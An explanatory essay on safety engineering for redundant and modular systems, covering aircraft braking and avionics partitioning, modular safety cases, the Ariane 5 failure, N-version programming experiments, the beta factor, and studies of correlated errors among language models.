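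The control unit commands both meter valves and the switch between paths, so its failure alone could stop the aircraft from braking. The selector valve has the same problem, because fluid from both pumps passes through it. Each therefore forms a set with one member and needs level A. If the loss of braking were catastrophic, level A would still not be enough, because the design would break the rule against single failures. The manufacturer would have to add something like a mechanical link from the pedals to the alternate meter valve, and a fluid path to that valve that bypasses the selector. This would also help with functional independence, because a direct link does a simpler job than a computer that calculates the pressure and prevents skids.

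Sorokos and colleagues chose level A for the example and acknowledge that a real braking system might need a lower one. The FAA does not apply its general rule to single failures that merely lengthen the stopping distance, because a separate rule already limits the increase to a factor of two. Even this small system allows 531,441 allocations of levels, and a program can search them for the cheapest. But, as with the automotive version, engineers still have to look for shared causes themselves.

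### Testing the claim of independence

Aircraft engineers do this through common cause analysis, which has three parts. A zonal analysis goes through the aircraft one area at a time and asks how the equipment installed there could affect its neighbours. A particular-risk analysis takes one event, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and follows the damage across all the systems in its path. A common-mode analysis takes each claim of independence and works through a list of things the items might share, including requirements, designs, components and maintenance procedures. The three would find different weaknesses in the brakes:

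| Analysis | What it might find in the braking system |
|---|---|
| Zonal | The pipes for both paths run side by side, and a leak from one could feed a fire that damages the other |
| Particular-risk | A strip of rubber from a burst tyre could cut both pipes |
| Common-mode | Both meter valves are the same model, or one mechanic could fit both of them incorrectly on the same night |

Manufacturers can't remove every shared cause of failure. The Certification Management Team gives the example of an engine that breaks up and throws a fragment into another engine, a risk that some aircraft layouts make unavoidable. Moving a pipe away from one danger can also expose it to another. In such cases the regulator accepts that the manufacturer has taken all practical precautions and justified the remaining risk.

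Shared mistakes in development have been more controversial. Regulators repeatedly discussed whether careful development is enough, or whether the design must also withstand a mistake that gets through. Differences between regulators slowed the approval of new aircraft, and the team met from February 2022 to April 2025 to settle the matter for systems such as electronic flight controls. It decided that manufacturers must work to the required assurance level and must also design the system so that, as far as is practical, one mistake cannot lead to a catastrophe. They might use different designs for redundant parts, or add a monitor that detects wrong behaviour and hands control to a backup, as long as the monitor does not contain the mistake it is meant to detect.

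The team sets no pass mark. It describes the assessment as inherently subjective, advises manufacturers to involve the regulator early, and concludes that full agreement on which results are acceptable would require overly prescriptive rules. A regulator's acceptance that two items are independent therefore means less than the word "independent" suggests, because it is an expert judgement about a particular design.

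The result also depends on how finely engineers divide the system. If they treat a flight control computer as one block, they can miss a mistake that would disable both normal control and the function that switches to the backup. If they divide it into individual filters and limiters, each piece may look simple enough to be free of errors, but in a complex system most errors may lie in how the pieces interact. When manufacturers argue that a part is too simple to contain a serious mistake, the team wants them to demonstrate this through tests and analysis that cover all foreseeable conditions. It also warns against cutting a complex system into many "simple" pieces to make the argument easier, because the argument could then miss errors in how the pieces interact.

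### Several programs on one computer

In older airliners, the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system each had their own computers, so a fault in one could not easily spread to the others. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, counts as many as 50 processors among the major functions of a large aircraft. This physical separation was expensive, and it sometimes made the aircraft harder to control. The throttle affects the angle of flight and the autopilot affects the speed, so with little coordination between their computers, each system kept disturbing what the other was controlling.

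In integrated modular avionics, several functions run on one shared computer system, with internal replication to protect against hardware faults. Because they share a system, the functions can interfere with one another, as programs on a shared car computer can. Rushby cites the Soviet spacecraft Phobos 1, which was lost when keyboard data overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

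Partitioning is meant to restore the old separation. Rushby's standard is that faults should stay as well contained as if each program had its own processor and devices, with dedicated lines for any communication. The guarantee has two parts:

- Partitioning in space means that a program cannot change another partition's software or private data, or command its private devices.
- Partitioning in time means that a program cannot affect the service another partition gets from shared resources, including when it gets access, for how long, and with how much delay.

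Hardware usually enforces the separation in space. A memory management unit checks every address a program tries to use, and only the core of the operating system can change the unit's settings. The core also saves the processor's registers when it suspends a program and restores them before that program runs again. To separate partitions in time, the core can give each one fixed slots in a repeating schedule, so a program stuck in a loop uses up only its own slots.

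These barriers let a manufacturer develop each program to the level it needs, as in a car computer with mixed ASILs. Rushby recommends partitions even between two programs at level A. Showing that a program has no unintended effects is harder than showing that it does its job, and sharing a computer creates ways for one program to affect another that assessors may not have considered when they assessed each program.

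In ISO 26262 terms, partitioning provides freedom from interference but not independence. If the processor fails, all the programs on it stop, so a function and its backup need separate hardware. Partitioning also does not prevent a program from sending wrong data through a permitted channel, so the receiving program has to be able to handle wrong data.

ARINC 653, the industry standard for this arrangement, defines how programs in partitions use the operating system. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing avionics software, explains that programs at different assurance levels can share a platform under the standard. But it quotes a warning that compliance with ARINC 653 does not assure robust partitioning. The manufacturer needs separate evidence that the barriers work on the actual processor.

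### Why regulators approve the aircraft and not its parts

*Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) argues that, even with partitions that contain faults well, a component cannot in general be approved once and then used in any aircraft. An interface describes how parts interact when they work, but approval also has to cover what happens when they fail. Rushby's example is Concorde's tyres, whose normal interfaces with the rest of the aircraft were mechanical forces and heat, which an engineer could specify. But a disintegrating tyre could pierce the fuel tanks in the wing, and that hazard would not have been in any interface document. The same tyre might not create this hazard on another aircraft, and the only way to find out is to examine the tyre and the aircraft together.

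Rushby thinks a narrower aim is feasible for software components that share a computer in a given aircraft. For example, one program might control an engine and another its thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. Engineers could assess each program on stated assumptions about the other, then show that each program satisfies the assumptions made about it. This reasoning needs care because it can become circular, with each guarantee depending on the other. Partitioning is also essential, because it ensures that a faulty program can affect the other only by doing its job wrongly or supplying bad data.

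The assumptions must also cover failure. Rushby divides them into normal assumptions and one or more levels of abnormal assumptions. Normally, the reverser's program might rely on accurate data from the engine controller. At the first abnormal level, it might receive no data but could still assume that the engine is under control. It would then have to guarantee that the reverser does something safe. A fault at one level must never push another component to a worse level, because failures could then spread from one component to the next.

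Features that seem helpful can break this rule. If the engine controller waits for confirmation that its data has arrived, and the reverser's program has failed, the controller may wait forever. Rushby therefore recommends that no component be able to hold up another, even if data sometimes goes missing as a result.

When Rushby wrote, American and European committees had begun work on how suppliers could transfer credit for completed assessments to the manufacturers who use their products. This work led to DO-297, published in 2005. Under DO-297, a regulator can accept a computing module first, then an application that runs on it, then the combined avionics system, and finally the system's installation in the aircraft. Acceptance of a module does not by itself permit its use in flight, but a manufacturer can reuse the evidence from the early steps for another aircraft if the conditions attached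 to that evidence still hold.

The legal test still applies to the whole aircraft. The FAA requires manufacturers to consider systems as installed, both separately and in relation to one another. It notes that individually minor or major failures can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

### Machine-learned components

Machine learning is hard to fit into this scheme. Development assurance relies on engineers tracing each requirement through the design to the code, which they cannot do for the parameters of a trained network. It would also be hard to show that such a network, for example one that finds the runway in camera images, is simple enough to test completely.

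The EU's regulator, EASA, has responded with what it calls learning assurance. In guidance from March 2024, it asks developers to define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the training data represents them, and give evidence that the trained model performs reliably on new inputs. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and models that have finished learning before they enter service. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aviation products that contain machine learning. These documents add to the existing safety assessment, so manufacturers must still show that no single failure of a trained network could be catastrophic.

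## How does one part of a modular safety case rely on another?

One part of a modular safety case relies on another by using a claim that the other part supports, under conditions that both parts state. Suppose an aircraft manufacturer buys a computer that runs several programs in separate partitions, and wants to use the supplier's argument that the programs cannot disturb one another. The manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the argument, but it has to know exactly what the supplier has shown and check that the supplier's conditions hold in its own aircraft.

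*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) extended Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) so that engineers could write safety arguments in modules. Kelly was concerned with shared aircraft computers, which can run many arrangements of programs. Engineers often have to reassess the whole of a conventional safety case after a change, and a case covering every possible arrangement would be too expensive for all but small systems.

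### What a module has to declare

A module contains the goals, argument, evidence and context for one aspect of a system. It can support a goal in another module. For instance, a software module can support a system-level module's claim that the software is safe. A module can also support an assumption used in another module. For example, an argument that engineers have controlled every identified hazard depends on the assumption that they have identified all the hazards, and a separate module can justify that assumption.

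A module's author publishes an interface so that others can use the module without studying all of it. The table shows interfaces for a program that controls an engine's thrust reverser and for the shared computer platform it runs on. The platform's claim and its limits come from an example in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007).

| Interface entry | Application module (reverser program) | Platform module (shared computer) |
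|---|---|---|
| Goals supported | The program deploys the reverser only on the ground | Programs can communicate only through defined channels |
| Goals needing support | Other programs cannot disturb this one | The power supply stays within its limits |
| Evidence | Program tests and code analysis | Tests of the partitions |
| Context | The program runs in partition r | The claim covers only partitions p and q |
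| Dependence on named modules | A hardware interlock prevents deployment in flight (interlock module) | The processor executes instructions correctly (hardware module) |

Kelly splits the last row into goals, evidence and context, making seven entries. The claim about the interlock is an away goal, a reference in one module to a goal that another module supports. Its symbol includes the other module's name, so a reader knows where to find the argument. By contrast, the application module does not yet specify where to find support for the claim that other programs cannot disturb this one.

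Authors can leave minor goals out of the interface, but they have to list all the context and evidence there, even if it appears only at the bottom of the argument. For example, the platform's engineers may have introduced the limit to partitions p and q several steps below the claim about communication. The limit still applies to that claim, but someone who read only the top of the argument would think the claim covered every partition.

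### Joining an application to its platform

To join the two modules, engineers first compare their goals. The application needs other programs not to disturb it, and the platform module shows that programs can communicate only through defined channels. The match is only partial, because another program could use up the processor's time without communicating. Kelly allows partial matches, but engineers then have to find support for the rest of the application's goal, for example a second platform goal that each program gets its share of processor time.

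Next, they check that the context and evidence are consistent. In this example they conflict, because the application runs in partition r and the platform's claim covers only p and q. The manufacturer could move the program to partition p or ask the supplier to extend its argument to r. Other conflicts are harder to see. One module's failure analysis might treat two sensors as independent, while a wiring diagram in another module shows that they share a power supply. Kelly describes this check as easy to state but hard to satisfy, because modules contain such varied evidence.

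The engineers also follow the cross-references to confirm that the interlock and hardware modules contain the claims that other modules cite from them.

No claim may support itself, even indirectly. Two modules can support each other without circularity if different claims are involved. For instance, the application might depend on the platform for processor time, while the platform depends on the application to send data in the right format. But it would be circular to argue that the application never writes outside its own memory because the platform prevents it, and that the platform's protection works because no application tries to write outside its memory. A diagram of only the modules would show arrows running both ways in either case, so engineers have to trace the individual claims.

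If the modules pass these checks, the engineers record the result in a contract. The contract lists the modules, the matching goals, the context and evidence they found consistent, and the cross-references they resolved. If the supplier later replaces the computer, the manufacturer can compare the new platform module with the contract instead of reviewing the whole safety case. Kelly advises engineers to word goals so that modules are easier to replace. The application module's goals should require separation between programs without specifying the mechanism, and should state only the minimum that is acceptable.

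### Assumptions, guarantees and circular reliance

Computer scientists have a more exact version of this idea, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for the statement that component M guarantees G whenever its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. The basic rule is

⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩ together imply ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩.

The symbol ∥ means that the components run together, and "true" is an assumption that always holds. In words, if M₁ guarantees A without assuming anything, and M₂ guarantees G assuming A, then the pair guarantees G. Since M₁ assumes nothing, its guarantee must hold whatever M₂ does. On a shared computer, this is realistic only with partitioning.

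A small example in Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) has three components. Component A assumes its input is below 20 and guarantees an output below twice its input. Component B makes the same assumption and guarantees an output below its input plus 15. Component C adds its two inputs. The complete system must keep its output below 50 whenever its input is below 10.

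Suppose that all the values are whole numbers, that A feeds B, and that C adds the outputs of A and B. The system's input is then at most 9, so A's output is at most 17. This satisfies B's assumption, so B's output is at most 31 and C's is at most 48. An engineer can work this out without looking inside the components. But if a new version of A guaranteed only an output below three times its input, A could send B a value as high as 26. That would violate B's assumption, so the engineer could no longer rely on B's guarantee.

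The reasoning is valid because it runs in one direction, from A to B to C. When two components rely on each other, it is tempting to argue that

⟨G₂⟩ M₁ ⟨G₁⟩ and ⟨G₁⟩ M₂ ⟨G₂⟩ together imply ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G₁ and G₂⟩.

This reasoning is not valid in general. Suppose the engine controller sends its data once it receives data from the reverser program, and the reverser program sends its data once it receives data from the controller. Each program does what its author promised. But when they run together, each waits forever for the other, so the two premises are true and the conclusion is false. Rushby warned of this circularity in aircraft software.

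Dividing the system's operation into time steps can repair the argument. Suppose both guarantees hold at the first step. If M₁ maintains G₁ at each new step as long as G₂ has held at every earlier step, and M₂ maintains G₂ as long as G₁ has, then both guarantees hold at the second step, therefore at the third, and so on. This works for guarantees that something bad never happens, such as a value leaving its permitted range. It doesn't work for the two waiting programs, because a guarantee that data will eventually arrive doesn't require it to arrive by any particular step.

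Safety arguments are mostly written in prose and rarely specify steps like these. If two modules rely on each other for the same claims, engineers have to show which claim holds first, or find separate evidence for one of them.

### Two attempts in avionics

*Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems* (Bate and Kelly, 2003) sets out a modular safety argument for a shared avionics computer. Each program has its own module of the argument. Other modules contain the arguments that the compiler translates programs correctly, that the hardware executes them correctly, and that every program gets enough time and memory. Many of these arguments are meant to hold whatever programs the computer runs. In Kelly's earlier version, this was the aim for 10 of the 13 modules, so a manufacturer that added a program would mainly have to revise the other three.

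One of those three covers interactions between programs. It has one branch for intended interactions, such as sending data, and another for unintended ones, such as corrupting another program's memory. Bate and Kelly take an awkward case from a European railway standard, in which a failed processor "babbles" on a shared data bus, causing unintended interference with another processor through an intentional connection.

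To see how much work the structure would save, Bate and Kelly imagine three changes to a system with two programs, A and B:

| Change | Modules that engineers have to revise |
|---|---|
| They rewrite A but keep all its obligations to other modules | A's module |
| They rewrite A so that it interacts differently with B | A's module and the interactions module |
| They change how the computer manages memory, which creates new ways for programs to interfere | The interactions module, possibly the modules for A and B, and perhaps the top-level argument |

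The saving is therefore largest when a change stays inside one component, and it can disappear when the change is to something all the components share.

Bate and Kelly also consider a control loop in which a health monitor checks a calculation. The monitor could rely on the calculation's own internal checks, but engineers would then need a contract between the two and have to revisit it whenever either changed. Bate and Kelly recommend separating the two where possible and having the monitor mainly check that inputs and outputs are within a valid range. A monitor like this is also less likely to repeat a mistake in the calculation.

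The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium that included BAE Systems and Westland Helicopters, tried the method on a larger scale. In 2006 the UK Ministry of Defence paid the group to develop a modular safety argument for an aircraft system. Kelly had proposed writing each contract as a table, and Fenn and colleagues report that the engineers found this difficult. The reasoning that connects one goal to another could be complicated, and the table had no place for it. The table was also separate from the GSN diagram, so readers of the diagram couldn't see the contract.

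The engineers also had trouble marking goals that needed support from another module. If they left such a goal undeveloped, readers couldn't tell whether the argument was unfinished or another module was meant to support the goal. If they named the supporting module, they had to edit the application's argument whenever they changed platform.

The group solved this by making the contract a GSN module with its own symbol. The application's goal points to the contract, which shows the platform goal that supports the application's goal, along with the reasoning, a justification and the relevant context. Engineers can then change platform by replacing the contract, without changing the application module. GSN normally forbids adding support beneath an away goal, because an away goal is only a reference. The group had to make an exception for contracts, which may add this support only if the goal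 has none in its own module.

The group also changed the test for consistent context. Modules by different companies will rarely describe their context in the same terms. For example, the platform module may refer to operating system modes unknown to the application's developers. Fenn and colleagues therefore ask whether the platform's goal satisfies the application's goal within the application's context, and whether all the contexts can be true at once. This test is more sensible, but it still depends on engineers noticing a conflict between two descriptions that share few words. Fenn and colleagues say the problem needs further work, and they give no figures on whether the modular case saved effort or helped reviewers find mistakes.

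### Components designed before the car

Car makers buy many components, such as microcontrollers and operating systems, that the supplier designed without knowing which car they would go into. ISO 26262 calls such a component a Safety Element out of Context (SEooC) and gives guidance on it in Part 10. Because the supplier cannot derive safety requirements from the hazards of a car that doesn't exist yet, it assumes the requirements that a car would probably place on the component, along with their ASILs. It also makes assumptions about the design around the component.

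These become the assumptions of use, which the supplier normally lists in a safety manual. The integrator, the company that builds the component into a system, has to confirm each of them for its own design. Suppose a microcontroller, according to its manual, reports a wrong calculation within 10 milliseconds, assuming that a separate circuit monitors the supply voltage. A steering manufacturer that uses it has to provide the monitoring circuit and work out how long the car can tolerate a wrong steering torque.

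If the answer is 5 milliseconds, the chip does not fit the design as it stands. The manufacturer can ask for a change to the chip, change the steering system (for example by adding a faster check), or show that the mismatch does not endanger the safety goal.

An SEooC is similar to a module in GSN. Its assumed requirements correspond to the goals the module supports, and its assumptions of use correspond to the module's conditions. A company that supplies a frontier model for other companies to build into their products is in a similar position to the chip supplier, but knows far less about where its model will be used. In both cases, the integrator can confirm only the assumptions that the supplier has written down.

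### The assumption that destroyed Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after its ignition sequence began, because its inertial reference system depended on an assumption that was true only of Ariane 4. The system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement, had been reused from Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the fault to a function that aligns the system before launch.

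On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could resume the countdown quickly after a late interruption. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the project kept it, presumably to avoid changing software that worked. The function calculated a value related to horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large to convert.

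The software responded by shutting down its processor. The backup unit ran the same program and had stopped for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error when designing the software. They identified seven variables that could cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. On Ariane 4, the speed-related value did stay within its limit. The project partners had agreed on the decision, but there was so much documentation that an outside reviewer was unlikely to notice it. The system's specification didn't mention the resulting restriction on its use, and the partners had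 also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of it.

Simulations of the whole flight could have revealed the problem. The project originally planned to include the real inertial units in these simulations, but in 1992 it decided to simulate the units instead, partly because it considered them fully qualified on their own. The Inquiry Board saw a definite risk in assuming that separate qualification, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the units for Ariane 5.

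Kelly cites the Ariane 5 accident as an example of what can happen when a module's interface does not expose its assumptions. *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems*, by Bates, Bate and colleagues, similarly describes it as a poor application of modular principles. The Inquiry Board recommended making all restrictions on the use of equipment explicit, checking the software's implicit assumptions against them, and including trajectory data in specifications. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, disputes the Board's diagnosis, arguing that the real causes were not errors in specifying or designing the software, and treats the accident as a case study in system engineering.

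A better interface would have helped but would not have been enough. Even if the supplier had declared the limit on horizontal speed, someone would have had to compare it with Ariane 5's trajectory, which the partners had decided to leave out.

### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises a more general objection in *Engineering a Safer World*. She argues that accidents often result from interactions among components that all meet their requirements. For example, when the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during its descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean a landing, so their software shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. Neither the legs nor the software had failed, so making them more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

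A modular safety case has a serious problem if each module shows only that a component meets its specification, because every module can be correct and the system can still be dangerous.

Bate and Kelly accept much of this. They call safety a property of the whole system rather than a sum of its parts, and they warn against confusing modular reasoning with modular behaviour. They reply that a safety case also needs modules about how the components interact and behave together. Kelly considers it a misconception that a modular case cannot deal with the behaviour of a whole system.

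The reply is correct, since modular GSN doesn't prevent engineers from adding an argument about interactions, but it doesn't answer the harder question of how they would know what to put in that argument.

Contracts can help with some interactions, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to be one of them. The software depended on the assumption that a signal from the legs meant a landing, but noise from the legs was known to make that false. If the two modules' contracts had included the assumption and the noise, an engineer comparing them would have had a good chance of seeing the conflict.

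Concorde's tyres are a harder case because nobody had defined an interface between the tyres and the fuel tanks, so there would have been no contract to check. In *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby asks for assurance that engineers have not overlooked any interfaces, such as those through the physical equipment that the software controls, and that faults or shared resources have not created unintended ones. To find such interfaces, engineers have to analyse the whole system. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of looking for unsafe interactions even where no component has failed. Engineers can start it while the design is still a concept.

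No analysis of this kind can be sure of finding everything. Ten components form 45 pairs that might interact, and 1,013 possible groups of two or more. People who set out to show that a system is safe may also not look hard for reasons why it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among Leveson's criticisms and answers that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some criticisms of the practice but find this one credible.

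The reply is more convincing when the design leaves few interactions to find. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) attributes the safety of air traffic control to deliberate separation. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors with tightly controlled handovers, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. Engineers can make a similar argument about a computer with well-tested partitions, because they have evidence that programs affect one another only through a short list of channels. Without such barriers, most of the safety argument has to go in the module on interactions, and engineers may have to reopen that module every time they change a component.

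## How often do supposedly independent components fail together?

Separately developed components usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In the best-known experiment, 27 separately written programs failed together about ten times as often as expected under independence. Experiments with language models give similar results. Adding a second component still tends to lower the chance of system failure, but by much less than multiplying the two failure probabilities would suggest.

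### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

N-version programming applies the idea of redundant hardware to software. Separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, the computer runs them all on the same input, and a voter picks the majority's answer. Supporters assumed that the versions would fail independently. Some concluded that each version could therefore be less reliable, and someone suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

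*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a 1984 test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities each wrote a program for an imaginary missile defence system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

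Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

By the same figures, a second version still helped. An average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and an average pair failed together on about 13. Adding a second version therefore cut the number of inputs on which every version failed by a factor of about 54. If the failures had been independent, the factor would have been nearly 2,000.

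The students worked at two universities 2,000 miles apart, but this did little to prevent common faults. All those that Knight and Leveson had examined by then involved programs from both universities. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, several students checked whether the angle at one point was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The shared faults arose because the students found the same parts of the problem hard, as they reported in a questionnaire. The specification was not the cause, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

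However, programs that share a fault can still fail mostly on different inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Counting the shared mistakes in the code is therefore not enough to predict how often programs will fail together.

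The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson also limit their conclusion to this one application. For a real system, the rate of joint failure would depend on how often the difficult inputs occurred in service, which tests on randomly generated inputs can't measure.

### Why difficult inputs make failures coincide

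A year before Knight and Leveson published their results, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained mathematically why this would happen. A program that fails on an input will fail every time it meets that input in the same state, so the probability that it fails comes from not knowing which inputs will arrive.

Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the proportion of all the programs that people might write from the specification that would fail on x. Suppose two teams work with no contact, so that their programs are two independent draws from all those possible programs. The chance that both fail on x is then θ(x) × θ(x). To get the chance that both fail on an input that has yet to arrive, take the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

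P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The second step rearranges the definition of variance. The first term, the squared mean, is what an engineer gets by multiplying the two failure probabilities. The second term is the variance of difficulty across inputs. Variance is never negative, so the true probability that both fail can't be lower than the product, and it equals the product only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

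For example, suppose 1 input in 100 is hard, half of all possible programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on any other input. On average, a program fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. If two programs failed independently, the probability of both failing on the same input would be 1 in 40,000. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 400, a hundred times higher. If the first program fails, the input must be hard, so the second has a 50 per cent chance of failing too.

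Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of aircraft flight control software. Landing in severe wind shear is harder to handle than level flight in perfect weather for every team that writes such software, even if the teams never meet. The same reasoning applies to hardware. If one of two identical cooling pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps, so the other is more likely to fail too.

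Under this theory, a majority vote also makes a wrong answer more likely when most developers would misunderstand a requirement. If 60 per cent of possible programs get an input wrong, the chance that at least two out of three get it wrong is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 65 per cent.

Using the formula to predict a particular system's reliability is much harder, because the variance is a property of all the programs people could have written, and a real project has only two or three of them. The formula does show that keeping teams apart cannot by itself justify multiplying their programs' failure probabilities.

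### How much can deliberately different methods help?

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the teams differ only by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if a project makes them use different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and

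P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Covariance measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike variance, it can be negative. If programs written by method A fail mainly on inputs that programs written by method B handle well, and vice versa, then one program from each method will fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

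In the earlier example, if 1 input in 100 is hard for each method but no input is hard for both, joint failures disappear. If a fifth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the chance of a joint failure is 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. This is five times lower than for two teams using the same method, but 20 times higher than under independence. A modest overlap therefore removes most of the theoretical advantage, and Littlewood thinks the covariance is probably positive in practice.

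Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether developing several versions of the same software is worth the effort. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus did this for its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777, because keeping the versions separate would have limited communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. The review found no reports of a catastrophic failure caused by software faults in systems with diverse versions, but manufacturers had published too little data to show how much of this was due to diversity.

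Identical copies of a program do not always fail together. In one computer system with two copies of the same software, the second copy kept working through 82 per cent of the failures that software caused in the first. The copies ran slightly out of step, so they were rarely in exactly the same state. In another experiment, researchers took programs from the Knight and Leveson study and retried a failed calculation with slightly altered inputs. The retry failed between 0 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the fault. These methods protect against faults that only an unusual combination of circumstances can trigger, but do little against a mistaken idea about what the program should do.

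### The beta factor

Engineers who have to put a number on common causes often use the beta factor, written β. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its partner. If each of two channels fails with probability p on a given occasion, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers the shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If p is 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000, and β is 5 per cent, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is about 9 × 10⁻⁹. The channels therefore fail together about five times in a million, which is about 500 times the rate of 1 in 100 million expected if they were independent. Shared causes account for more than 99 per cent of these joint failures.

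| β | Chance that both channels fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | Equal |
| 5% | 5 in a million | 500 times higher |
| 7% | 7 in a million | 700 times higher |
| 40% | 40 in a million | 4,000 times higher |

The last two rows use the range for which Littlewood says some hardware data exist. The factor also affects how reliable each component has to be. Littlewood cites the example of a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 occasions. If failures were independent, each component could fail 18 times in 1,000, but a realistic allowance for common causes lowers that limit to about five.

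The model assumes that β stays the same as the components improve, and Littlewood doubts this. Suppose better testing makes each channel ten times as reliable but finds none of the shared faults. Each channel now fails once in 100,000 occasions, the pair still fails together five times in a million, and β has risen from 5 to 50 per cent. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that testing may catch the mistakes peculiar to one program more easily than the misunderstandings that many programmers share. There is little hard evidence either way, but an engineer who measures β on unreliable early versions and applies it to the finished product could be much too optimistic.

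### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Two large studies from 2025 suggest that language models often make the same mistakes, which makes one model a less independent check on another than it may seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

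Two accurate models agree on most questions just because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce at the models' levels of accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

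For instance, two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 81 per cent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 88 per cent, the similarity is 0.07/0.19, or a little under 0.4. The full version of the measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) highlights two of the findings: errors became more correlated as models became more capable, and a model acting as a judge favoured models that resembled it.

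These studies cover many models, but multiple-choice questions exaggerate some kinds of agreement. Models may choose the same wrong answer because it is especially tempting. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models are all marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, which would affect the best models most. Neither study measures how often a model and its safety filter fail together on a dangerous request.

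Programming tests avoid these problems because a program can fail in many ways. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 224 problems in five programming languages, using three prompt styles. They discarded solutions that failed basic tests and checked whether the rest failed on the same inputs. If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, they would be expected to share one failure by chance (6 × 5/30). About 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 72 per cent.

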